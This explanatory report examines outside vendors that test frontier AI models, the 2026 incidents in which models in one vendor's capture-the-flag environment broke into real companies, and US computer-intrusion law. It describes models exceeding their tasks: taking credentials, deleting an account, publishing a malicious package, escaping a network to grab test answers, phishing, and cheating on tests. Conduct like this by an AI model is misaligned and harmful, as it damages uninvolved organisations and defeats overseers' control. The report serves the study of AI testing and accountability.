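# Liability and Technical Standards for Vendors That Test Frontier AI Models

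## What evaluation vendors do and why developers share them

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, test them for dangerous abilities before releasing them. They do some of this testing themselves and leave some to evaluation vendors, which are outside organisations that design, host or run tests of a developer's models. The industry is young and small, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all used some of the same few vendors even though they compete with one another.

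This arrangement failed publicly in the summer of 2026. A fault in the test environment of one vendor, an Israeli startup called Irregular, let models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reach the open internet, and some of those models broke into the systems of organisations uninvolved in the tests. Whether such organisations can recover their losses, and from whom, depends a good deal on who wrote the task, who controlled the network and who switched off the model's filters.

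### Why developers test before release

Developers' safety frameworks are written policies that tie particular dangers to particular precautions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes a two-stage process. Assessors first measure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds protections and tests them to see whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The results help the developer decide how heavily to guard the model and whether to go ahead with it at all, but they do not prove it safe. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in roughly the first year of the UK government's AI Security Institute, the institute's staff judged the science too immature for a test to work as a certificate.

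The usual test of hacking ability is the capture-the-flag task, which researchers borrowed from human hacking competitions. The designer sets up one or more machines, hides a secret string of characters (the flag) on one of them, and gives the model a goal, some facts about the setting and tools such as a command line. The model has to break in to reach the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) adds that the surrounding story is fictional and that the task prescribes no method. Each attempt is called a run, and the record of the model's instructions, reasoning and actions is called a transcript. On Irregular's platform, the flag is usually a random string that nobody could guess, and a run counts as a success if the string appears anywhere in the model's commands or output, so no expert has to judge the result.

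This makes scoring easy, but a flag counts however the model obtained it. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), searched its old transcripts for cheating and found that some models had looked up walkthroughs on the internet, while others had crashed a server instead of exploiting the weakness the task's author intended. An open network connection can therefore distort a measurement even when nobody outside the test is harmed.

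Designers have nonetheless moved towards realism. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* traces the tests from multiple-choice questions, through competition puzzles, to lifelike attack scenarios. In one scenario, described in Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company try to get into a production database. It has to survey the company's systems, find private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Irregular argues that such tests sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers have it. The UK's AI Security Institute goes further, testing models with access to the open internet and with some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). However, Anthropic points out that if every good test environment looks real, a model cannot treat a realistic target as a clear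 sign that it has left the exercise.

Disabling the filters is normal practice in these tests. The public version of a model has protections against misuse, including classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. A tester who leaves the filters on learns how well they work but little about what the model could do for someone who got past them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* notes that developers frequently give the US centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. How much developers remove varies. In the Irregular tests, Anthropic removed its classifiers and its usual misuse monitoring but kept the safety training built into the model. For some other tests, developers use a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to answer any request, including harmful ones.

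Anthropic concedes that testing without these safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did in 2026. Containment means the controls that keep a model under test from reaching systems outside the evaluation environment, which is the set of machines, network, story and tools used in the test. When the safeguards are off, the vendor's network settings have to block actions that the developer's own software would block in ordinary use.

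### Four jobs with one name

People in the field use "third-party evaluation" for at least four jobs. One is supplying test sets (the tasks with their hidden answers and scoring rules). Another is hosting the evaluation environment, which lets the host control what the model can reach. A third is running the tests, which includes choosing the prompts and the number of attempts, and reading the transcripts. The fourth is independently judging how dangerous a model is, or whether the developer's own evidence supports its conclusions.

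The distinction matters because vendors can cause different kinds of harm depending on the job they do. A host can leave a test environment connected to the internet, while an organisation that only reviews documents can mislead everyone who reads its opinion. A supplier of test sets can also endanger third parties. Part of the problem in 2026 was a fictional company name that matched a real web domain, and a mistake like that is present wherever the task is run. In Anthropic's account, the jobs were split: Irregular chose the name and built the environment, while Anthropic's prompt wrongly told the model that it had no internet access.

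Five organisations that recur in this report all tested OpenAI's o3 model, according to the company's survey answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, tested the model's skill at evasion, simulated network attacks and exploiting software flaws. METR measured how well the model could work on its own, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, meaning strategic deception by the model. The US centre tested for cyber and biological risks. The UK institute examined those too, along with chemical risks, autonomy and an early version of the safeguards.

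Irregular is the clearest example of a commercial vendor. It writes most of its tasks in-house, hosts environments for them and runs the simulations. It has also published an assessment of GPT-5, so it does some judging too. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that the company has about 35 employees and raised $80 million in 2025 at a valuation of $450 million.

METR, a nonprofit, leans towards work that requires judgement. It designs and runs its own tests, but it also investigates incidents, and its *Why donate?* describes a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. Apollo Research, a public benefit corporation, has been moving in the same direction. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before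 release is too late to catch dangers that arise while the developer is using the model internally. Apollo wants assessors to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

The two government bodies both run tests and help others run them. The AI Security Institute runs its own tests and gives away Inspect, its software for writing and running them. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it, and it also works on good testing practice for others. By October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), though most documents use the older name. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its officials had recently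 been asked to report informally to a White House office as well.

These testers are funded in different ways. Irregular's customers are the developers whose models it tests. OpenAI states in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, in cash or free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the findings. Some assessors decline the compensation. METR takes no funding from AI companies and relies mainly on donations, but it does accept large amounts of free model use from them. It also lists the UK institute among its funders, so one tester on this list partly funds another. Paying assessors regardless of their findings removes the most direct incentive to flatter a customer but leaves the weaker incentive of hoping to be hired again.

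### Why the same vendors keep turning up

Few organisations can do this work. According to the Frontier Model Forum, experts who combine skill at drawing out a model's abilities with deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity are "scarce". The Forum also expects an assessor to show that it can protect a developer's secrets before it receives privileged access, so a vendor that has already satisfied one developer's security team has an advantage with the next. Globes, citing CNBC, counts Irregular among the few organisations able to conduct advanced cyber tests and names only two others, METR and Apollo Research.

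Demand has meanwhile grown. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the pilot with the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had announced, and the actual access appears narrower. In early December, six companies agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Even so, six companies looking for auditors in the same few weeks will probably share some of them.

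Short deadlines are another reason developers share vendors. Irregular says a typical job involves at least thousands of simulations, run on the new model and at least one older model for comparison, with a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. By contrast, the AI Security Institute allowed one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, for even its lightest, fully automated tier of testing. Three days is too short to design a realistic corporate network from scratch, so a developer on that schedule needs an existing environment, which a competitor has very likely used.

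Sharing a vendor also makes results easier to compare. Comparison is otherwise difficult, as the Frontier Model Forum admits, because assessors design their studies differently and the field has no agreed technical standards. Testing several developers' models on one vendor's tasks avoids much of this problem. Developers cannot copy the tasks and run them in-house because Irregular keeps most of its library private. Models tend to memorise the answers to published tests, and memorised answers don't show what a model can do.

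### What sharing does to risk

The same features that make a shared vendor useful also spread its mistakes. A bad setting in a shared environment affects every customer's runs until somebody notices it, whereas a bad setting in an environment that one developer built for itself affects only that developer's runs.

A rare fault in a shared test environment is hard for any one developer to notice. If the fault appears in one run out of 10,000, and four developers each do 3,000 independent runs, each developer has about a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) of having at least one transcript that shows it. The chance that it appears at least once across all 12,000 runs is about 70 per cent. Third parties on the internet are exposed to this combined risk, but each developer sees only its own records. The numbers of developers and runs are invented, but the fault rate is of a realistic order of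 magnitude, since Irregular puts its incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations.

Incidents can be hard to find even with the transcript. They usually happened late in a run, often after hundreds of steps, in logs already full of hacking that was part of the test. When Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, it missed another set of runs with internet access, which included a fourth intrusion.

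Only the vendor can compare its customers' transcripts, unless its contracts prevent it from keeping them. According to OpenAI (2026), Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July 2026 what it had found, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. If Irregular had said nothing, OpenAI would have had to find the problem itself. Confidentiality terms can restrict this kind of sharing. Contract excerpts published by OpenAI classify the outputs of its unreleased models, and the work a supplier produces with them, as confidential information. OpenAI does not say which suppliers agreed to these terms. A vendor bound by them could presumably still warn its other customers about a fault in its own network, but it would need permission to show them the evidence. Irregular now wants rules for sharing transcripts to be agreed in advance.

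Sharing a vendor has some safety benefits. One fix by the vendor protects every customer, and a vendor that sees many models can learn faster than a developer that sees only its own. But a measurement error is harder to detect when developers share it. If a task is too easy, every developer's model looks more dangerous than it is, and comparing results across developers will not reveal the mistake.

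### Who stands where in law

The developer has a contract with the vendor, which should settle payment, secrecy and the scope of the test (the permitted targets, actions and networks). If the vendor rents its machines, it has a separate contract with a cloud host, and the developer may have no contract with that host. The test may also harm an outsider, meaning a person or organisation that has no agreement with the vendor or the developer.

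Lawyers sort the possible claims by where the obligation comes from. Contract liability arises when one party breaks a promise to the other. Tort liability arises when someone wrongfully injures another, whether or not the two had an agreement. The most familiar ground for it is carelessness, which the law calls negligence. Regulatory liability arises when someone violates a statute or an agency's regulations, and a public authority can then impose a fine or an order. An outsider has no contract to rely on and will normally have to sue in tort. A developer that wants its money back from a vendor will look first at their contract, which may cap what the vendor owes.

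A vendor can cause harm in two ways. It can do damage during a test, such as when a model breaks into a real company's database. The loss is immediate, and the victim is usually an outsider. It can also report a wrong result that someone relies on. If the vendor understates a model's hacking ability, the developer may release the model with weak protections, and people who have never heard of the vendor may suffer months later. If the vendor overstates the danger, the developer may hold back a product unnecessarily and lose revenue.

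Harm of the second kind requires that someone acted on the result, which is not certain. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Casper and colleagues reviewed 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. For 154 of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. Companies may well have responded in private, but someone who sues over a wrong result would need evidence of what the developer did with it.

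## The 2026 intrusions from one vendor's test environment

The intrusions from Irregular's environment harmed outsiders during the tests themselves, and those outsiders had not agreed to anything. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed their involvement within a week of one another in the summer of 2026, and Google followed in September. Almost everything known about the intrusions comes from these four developers and Irregular. An injured outsider might sue any of the five, which is a reason to read their explanations with some care.

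Anthropic's account is by far the most detailed. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from one of its own tests and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 runs for cases where its model, Claude, had reached the internet. On 30 July it reported three incidents in Irregular's environment, across six runs. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and a seventh run. By then the company had also searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

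In all seven runs, which were capture-the-flag tasks, the prompt wrongly told the model that it had no internet access. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a model that failed to reach its intended target had plenty of time to try elsewhere.

### What Claude did to outsiders

In July, Anthropic rated a case of mistaken identity as the most serious of the intrusions. Irregular had invented a company for one exercise, and a real company had nearly the same name. Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of the invented company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then searched for anything else belonging to the company and found the real company. Three other runs also reached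 the real company.

Together, the four runs yielded login credentials and access to a database holding several hundred rows of live customer data. The July report mentioned only that information was taken. According to the September assessment, the model in one run also downloaded the users' email addresses, collected chat histories and deleted a user account, continuing until the site's backend stopped responding. Whether the model caused that failure would matter to any claim by the company.

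The company may also have trouble working out which model caused which damage. The model found accounts on the site that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left, and Irregular confirms that several customers' models targeted the same domain. Attributing the damage would probably require logs from competing developers.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most people install Python software. A document in the exercise told the invented company's staff to install a package that did not exist on the registry, so the model used that package's name, expecting the company to install it. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. One firm's scanner exposed its credentials, and the model used them to enter the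 firm's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package, but the model was preparing another when its session timed out.

Anthropic thinks it's plausible, but isn't sure, that the task's designer intended this as the solution. If so, the task called for an act that is harmless only on a closed network, and the vendor contributed to the harm through the task's design as well as the wrong network setting.

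In another exercise, the target machine was set to shut down after 24 hours. When it did, an internal research model searched for it elsewhere. The model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, mistook neighbouring machines for part of the competition and broke into one company's application. It downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the machine remotely. Later it recognised the company as real and stopped. In July, Anthropic cited this as a sign that newer models might behave better. But the model's stopping may have been luck, because when Anthropic's researchers replayed the transcript from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of attempts.

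The remaining incident happened in January 2026, about three months before the earliest of the others. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it an address that another machine was using. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working, and it tried seven more times. It also left the environment by the same route as the research model, found a password on a third party's machine and gained administrator access. There it collected further credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information. Although Irregular's network let the model out, Anthropic's software kept it from stopping, so Anthropic's share in the harm is clearest in this incident.

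### The other three developers

OpenAI published its account on 4 August, six days after Irregular told it about the problem. The incident resembles the name clash in Anthropic's report. A fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and a model that had been told it was offline exploited a basic weakness in the real website. It then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, although its audit was still under way.

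Meta has said less. Its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement of 5 August, quoted by Willison (2026) in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The model was Muse Spark 1.1. People familiar with the matter told Mann, for *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, that it had also changed the victim's internal systems. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, Meta has since said that the intrusion happened in early July, that the model changed a website's database, and that Meta's security staff reviewed more than 10,000 records of its activity. Although Meta's statement blamed only Irregular, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a letter questioning the company's own containment, monitoring and process for authorising tests with reduced safeguards.

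Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in one run the model guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two it used credentials it had found in a public repository. Google says the model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google also denies the intrusions caused any damage.

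Irregular says it told all the relevant developers in late July, but the public learned in stages over seven weeks, as Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. Because the incidents shared one badly configured environment, Constantin sees the case as being about managing suppliers, rather than about what models can do, as it would be if four developers had each lost control of a model. This reading usefully corrects the early coverage, but it leaves out what the models did once they were online.

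| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Claude Opus 4.6 enters a third party's machine; nobody notices until August |
| April | Earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July |
| May | Gemini enters three companies' systems |
| Early July | Muse Spark 1.1 enters another company's systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the separate Hugging Face intrusion |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review and halts its cyber tests |
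| 24 July | It has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies Irregular and tries to reach the three organisations, succeeding with two |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its first report |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| 5 August | Meta confirms its incident |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its account |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes its second assessment, with the January incident |
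| 18 September | Google confirms its three incidents |
| 3 November | Irregular's chief executive gives his explanation |

The disclosures report a total of nine organisations that models broke into: four in Anthropic's account, three in Google's and one each in OpenAI's and Meta's. This total probably counts some organisations more than once, because several models attacked the same domain. But it leaves out the other firms whose scanners ran the malicious package.

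### How the network came to be open

In its July report, Anthropic gave two different explanations, "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and a misconfiguration that neither company knew about until Anthropic's review. A misunderstanding would mean that the two companies had different ideas of what they had agreed, and that either could have prevented the trouble by writing the terms down. A misconfiguration would be much worse for Irregular, since it would mean that both companies wanted a closed network and whoever set it up did so wrongly.

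OpenAI and Meta both describe a misconfiguration. Irregular's account is less clear. It wrote in its August post that internet access had been available unintentionally. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) dates the post to August 14. Irregular also defended controlled internet access in some tests and promised a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with customers, to prevent future misunderstandings. An unnamed source gave Sabin an account closer to a misunderstanding, saying that such evaluations typically had internet access and that Irregular and the developers were not fully aligned on the procedures and safeguards.

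Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave a more direct account at a conference in London on 3 November. According to EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, he said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular corrected the problem the same day. He also mentioned time pressure. His account deserves more weight than the anonymous one because he is a named executive speaking against his own company's interest. The same-day fix also suggests that closing the network was not technically difficult. Poor communication may still explain why none of the customers caught the error. The setup instructions that passed between Irregular and each developer would settle the matter, but they do not appear to be public.

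Irregular and Anthropic also describe the models' instructions differently. Irregular stresses that the instructions in the name-clash exercise included the target's internal addresses, and that the models went elsewhere without being told to. Anthropic concedes that its prompts never stated which systems were in scope. They can both be right, because instructions can include a target's address without saying that other systems are off limits. Opus 4.7 treated the real company as part of the exercise because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the names matched.

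Irregular and Anthropic also differ on how many things went wrong. Irregular wrote that the problem came from "a single evaluation scenario" and that the later disclosures were not materially separate incidents. But according to Anthropic's reports, the three incidents it disclosed in July each used a different fictional scenario, and the January incident used another challenge. The models also got out of the test environment in different ways. A badly chosen company name explains only what happened in the name-clash exercise, where the machine Claude was working on had direct internet access. The research model and Opus 4.6 got out through other machines in their exercises, and Mythos 5 used credentials it found during the task.

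Irregular's claim is easier to defend if "the same issue" means only that isolation was missing across its environment. But that fault is much broader than one bad scenario, and the difference could affect how an insurer counts the losses.

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* collects objections from several security specialists. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said, "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He also found that Irregular's post blamed the name clash first on human oversight, then on the obscurity of the real domain, and then, among its lessons, on people registering new domains after a test has been designed. Woodward argued that only one of these could be the actual cause.

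He is right about the last, but the first two are compatible, since a reviewer can overlook an obscure website. Irregular's wording implies that the domain already existed when its staff checked the name, so new registrations are a poor explanation for this case. Obscurity is not much of an excuse either, because anyone can look up whether a domain is registered, however few people visit it.

Woodward had a stronger complaint about Irregular's statement that it had no evidence of a breach of its customers' systems. He said this was probably true but potentially misleading, because the victims were not customers. Justin Elze, of the security consultancy TrustedSec, was unimpressed by Irregular's explanation of how difficult it is to monitor such tests, since he regarded monitoring them as essentially the company's job. The Record also criticized Irregular for not saying whether affected third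 parties had been notified, but this seems mistaken, because Irregular's post, at least as it now reads, states that they were.

Irregular never gave a total number of cases, only an upper limit on the rate and a reference to "a handful". Martin reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026) that a spokesperson declined to go into details when asked in early August whether the problem had affected customers other than the three already known. A week later, Irregular wrote that it had timed its post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google did not comment publicly for another five weeks. If Irregular had told every relevant developer in late July, as it later said, it already knew about Google when it made that statement. Customer confidentiality may explain why Irregular withheld the number, but it doesn't make the statement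 accurate.

### How much the models contributed

Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened on a properly closed network. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend, but it withdrew that judgement in September. It now faults the models for interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue and for continuing to pursue the task when doing so could cause harm, which means that part of the cause lay in the models Anthropic had built.

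Most of the evidence comes from replays, in which researchers stopped a transcript shortly before a harmful action, edited what the model could see and ran it on from there many times. Opus 4.7 interacted with the real company's site in about 69 per cent of unedited replays. Adding evidence that the company was a long-established business made almost no difference. A notice on the site stating that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read the site. A firm prohibition from the operator reduced interactions to zero. Opus 4.7 had already worked out that its target was real, but it had no clear statement that the target was off limits, which Anthropic could have included when it wrote the prompt.

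Mythos 5 was harder to stop. It first wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be unacceptable, then concluded that the internet it had reached was simulated. The researchers later showed each piece of evidence separately to copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly judged that it was dealing with real systems for only about 1 per cent of its actions. In replays from the point where it was about to commit to the malicious package, stronger signs that the systems were real raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from 11 to 88 per cent, but it took actions outside the test environment about as often as before. Only a direct statement that a machine was live on the public internet made it abandon its original route to publishing the package.

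The replays cast some doubt on Anthropic's view in July that a prompt setting out the scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether. A reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. The actual run had nearly 1,900 actions, so a sentence at the start might have lost its effect long before it was needed. These figures only approximate what would have happened, because another Claude model simulated the outside world's responses in the longer replays and AI graders classified most of the results.

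Anthropic also believes that one of its training decisions probably contributed to the model's unusually poor conduct. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises designed to teach the model to accept failure rather than get around a legitimate obstacle. It chose the version without the exercises, partly because employees found it much more usable. Its safety tests at the time showed only a small difference between the two. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving the exercises out was a mistake. That admission could matter as much to an outsider suing Anthropic as anything Irregular did to its network.

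Google told Xinhua that it does not regard Gemini's conduct as misalignment. Gemini may have behaved better, since Google says the model stopped in all three cases. But Anthropic took a similar view of its own models until it looked more closely.

An independent finding would help here. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts and employees, and Anthropic will allow those employees to share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published the results. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They worked solely from that risk report, so their review does not check Anthropic's account of the intrusions.

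### Two events with other causes

In Irregular's tests, the models could get online without breaking through a barrier, and by most accounts nobody meant to give them access. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the models did break out. OpenAI was running that test itself, on a network closed except for an internal service that supplied software packages, and its models escaped through a previously unknown flaw. They then entered Hugging Face's systems to obtain the test's answers. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face noticed the attack and reported it to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in a test that began on 25 July, so that they could fetch tools as a real attacker would. It named the networks they could attack and listed several systems as out of bounds,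 but still identified 19 unsanctioned events. Two involved an OpenAI model. Martin describes others in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 posed as people who did not exist, slipped malicious code into a genuine software project and tried to trick real developers with phishing emails. The institute told The Record that its investigation had found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that it may have contributed to the events by never telling the models how they could and could not use the internet.

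## Computer-intrusion law and the question of intent

Using stolen credentials to enter a company's database is normally a federal crime in the United States. If a model does this from a vendor's test environment, the vendor probably commits no crime, provided it honestly believed that the environment was closed, because the main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), requires an intention to get into someone else's computer. An outsider suing for damages under the Act must also prove that intention, because the claim depends on a violation.

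### What the Act requires

The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* contains the Act's full text. The offence closest to the 2026 intrusions is section 1030(a)(2), which applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and thereby obtains information from a "protected computer". The term covers any machine used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, so almost any company's web server qualifies. Both companies and individuals can be defendants.

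Access means entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a database. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered who accesses a website when an AI agent acts for a user. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose browser assistant shopped on Amazon's site for users who asked it to. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, treated the assistant as a tool and asked who was using it. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the user's computer and sent back instructions, but never communicated directly with Amazon's servers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had stressed this point in a brief that the court quoted at length. The court concluded that the user had probably accessed Amazon's computers and Perplexity had not.

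A test run has no equivalent of the shopper. The commands reach the outsider's server from machines in the vendor's environment, and the only people who gave instructions are the staff who wrote the task and started the run, so the ruling gives a vendor little help on the question of access. The ruling is also narrow. Smith left open whether a company could control an agent closely enough to be the one gaining access, and did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the court did not rule on authorisation or loss either.

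Lack of authorisation is the easiest element to prove. The outsiders had not consented, and the models got in by guessing passwords or using credentials they had found. The 15 systems that ran Claude's malicious package are a harder case, because their owners downloaded it themselves. But Claude then used one security firm's leaked credentials to enter that firm's database, which looks like ordinary unauthorised access.

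Other offences in the Act concern damage, meaning any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Copying customer records does not obviously impair them, though section 1030(a)(2) covers the copying. Deleting a user account or changing a website's database does count as damage. The offences differ mainly in the mental state that each requires:

| Offence | Conduct and mental state | Result | Mental state about the result |
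|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentional access without authorisation | Information obtained | None specified |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly causing the transmission of a program, code or command | Damage | Intention |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorisation | Damage | Recklessness |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without authorisation | Damage and loss | None specified |

### The argument from recklessness

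Four days after Anthropic's first report, lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr argued that companies running such tests could be liable under section 1030(a)(5)(B). The argument that Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, put forward has roughly these premises:

1. The company gave a highly capable model the task of exploiting software vulnerabilities.
2. It deliberately disabled the model's safeguards.
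3. It kept the test environment connected, at least partly, to external networks.
4. Doing all this showed reckless disregard of a known risk.
5. Recklessness of this kind is enough for liability under (a)(5)(B).

The first premise is true of all the tests in question. The second is true of the developers, but less clearly true of the vendor. Anthropic itself removed its classifiers, although Irregular presumably knew that its customers tested with reduced safeguards.

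The third premise fits OpenAI's own test much better than it fits Irregular's. OpenAI deliberately left a software package service connected, and its models escaped through it. Irregular says it never meant to provide internet access. Cohen and colleagues treat the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents together, but another law firm, Lowenstein Sandler, warns that they arose from materially different control failures.

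The fourth premise depends on the third, since a vendor cannot knowingly disregard a connection it doesn't know about. The vendor could still be reckless about whether the network was closed, for example if its staff suspected a problem and skipped the check to meet a deadline. A claimant could cite the remark by Irregular's chief executive about time pressure, but it falls well short of showing that anyone suspected a problem.

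The argument fails because its fifth premise is false. In section 1030(a)(5)(B), recklessness applies to the damage, and the defendant must still have accessed the computer intentionally and without authorisation. A claimant who can prove intentional access has little need to prove recklessness, because (a)(5)(C) covers damage that the defendant neither intended nor foresaw. Recklessness mainly increases the maximum sentence, which for a first offence rises from one year to five if the intrusion caused one of the harms listed in the statute, such as $5,000 of loss.

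Neither precedent in the alert fills the gap. In *Bowen v. Porsche*, the court found that a car owner had adequately alleged intent after a remote software update caused unintended damage, but the carmaker had sent that update on purpose. The other precedent, the best-known case under the Act, needs a closer look.

### The Morris worm and the sealed environment

In November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a self-copying program, or worm, onto the early internet to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. He designed it to enter computers on which he had no account, partly by guessing passwords. He tried to limit how often it copied itself but misjudged the rate, and machines crashed at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. A jury convicted him. On appeal, he argued that the government had to prove he intended the harm as well as the access.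 The Second Circuit rejected this argument in *United States v. Morris* (1991), holding that the word "intentionally" in the statute applied only to the access.

In *Morris*, the defendant did not choose each victim, and nobody directed the worm after its release, but the court still treated the worm's intrusions as his. A vendor therefore cannot escape liability merely because no employee picked the target.

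However, Morris put his program on a live network so that it would enter other people's computers, whereas a vendor that believes its environment is sealed intends the model to break only into machines the vendor set up for the purpose. In 1986 Congress changed the mental state in section 1030(a)(2) from "knowingly" to "intentionally", and a Senate report explained that the change was meant to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. The judges in *Morris* relied on that report and read the same purpose into the damage offence. Access through a network that somebody forgot to close fits the description in the Senate report well. The legal scholar Orin Kerr notes in the *New York University Law Review* that most unauthorised-access statutes require the person to know both that they are gaining access and that they lack authorisation.

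The rule of lenity limits how far a court can stretch the Act to fit AI. Under this rule, judges resolve genuine ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Smith applied it to Amazon's civil claim because the same words must have the same meaning in civil and criminal cases.

### Whose intent counts

Some of the transcripts would be damning evidence against a human tester. Mythos 5, for example, published its package after writing that doing so on the real internet would be unacceptable. If a vendor's employee had knowingly entered an outsider's system on the job, the vendor could well be liable, since US law generally holds companies responsible for what their employees do within the scope of their work.

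A model is not an employee in this sense. Ahmed Ghappour, a lawyer with long experience of hacking cases, told TechCrunch that an AI agent is not a person whose intent the law could recognise. He doubted that victims could persuade a court that a language model had "intentionally" hacked them, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI等模型接连失控发动攻击，谁该承担法律责任？* (2026), a Chinese report on the interviews. The Ninth Circuit's description of an agent as a tool supports his view. The model's reasoning could still be evidence of what its developer should have expected, though that is a separate question from intent.

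Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a way around this problem that does not treat AI systems as persons. They would have courts examine three observable features of a system: its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care. Courts would then map how people, companies and AI systems contributed to the harm, and use the map to divide responsibility among the people and companies.

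For the 2026 intrusions, such a map would help separate the role of Irregular's network from that of Anthropic's prompts and training. This seems useful for dividing the cost of an accident, but it would do much less to prove a hacking offence. The transcripts clearly show that Claude pursued the flag, and both companies wanted it to. A prosecutor lacks evidence that anyone at either company meant it to do so in an outsider's system.

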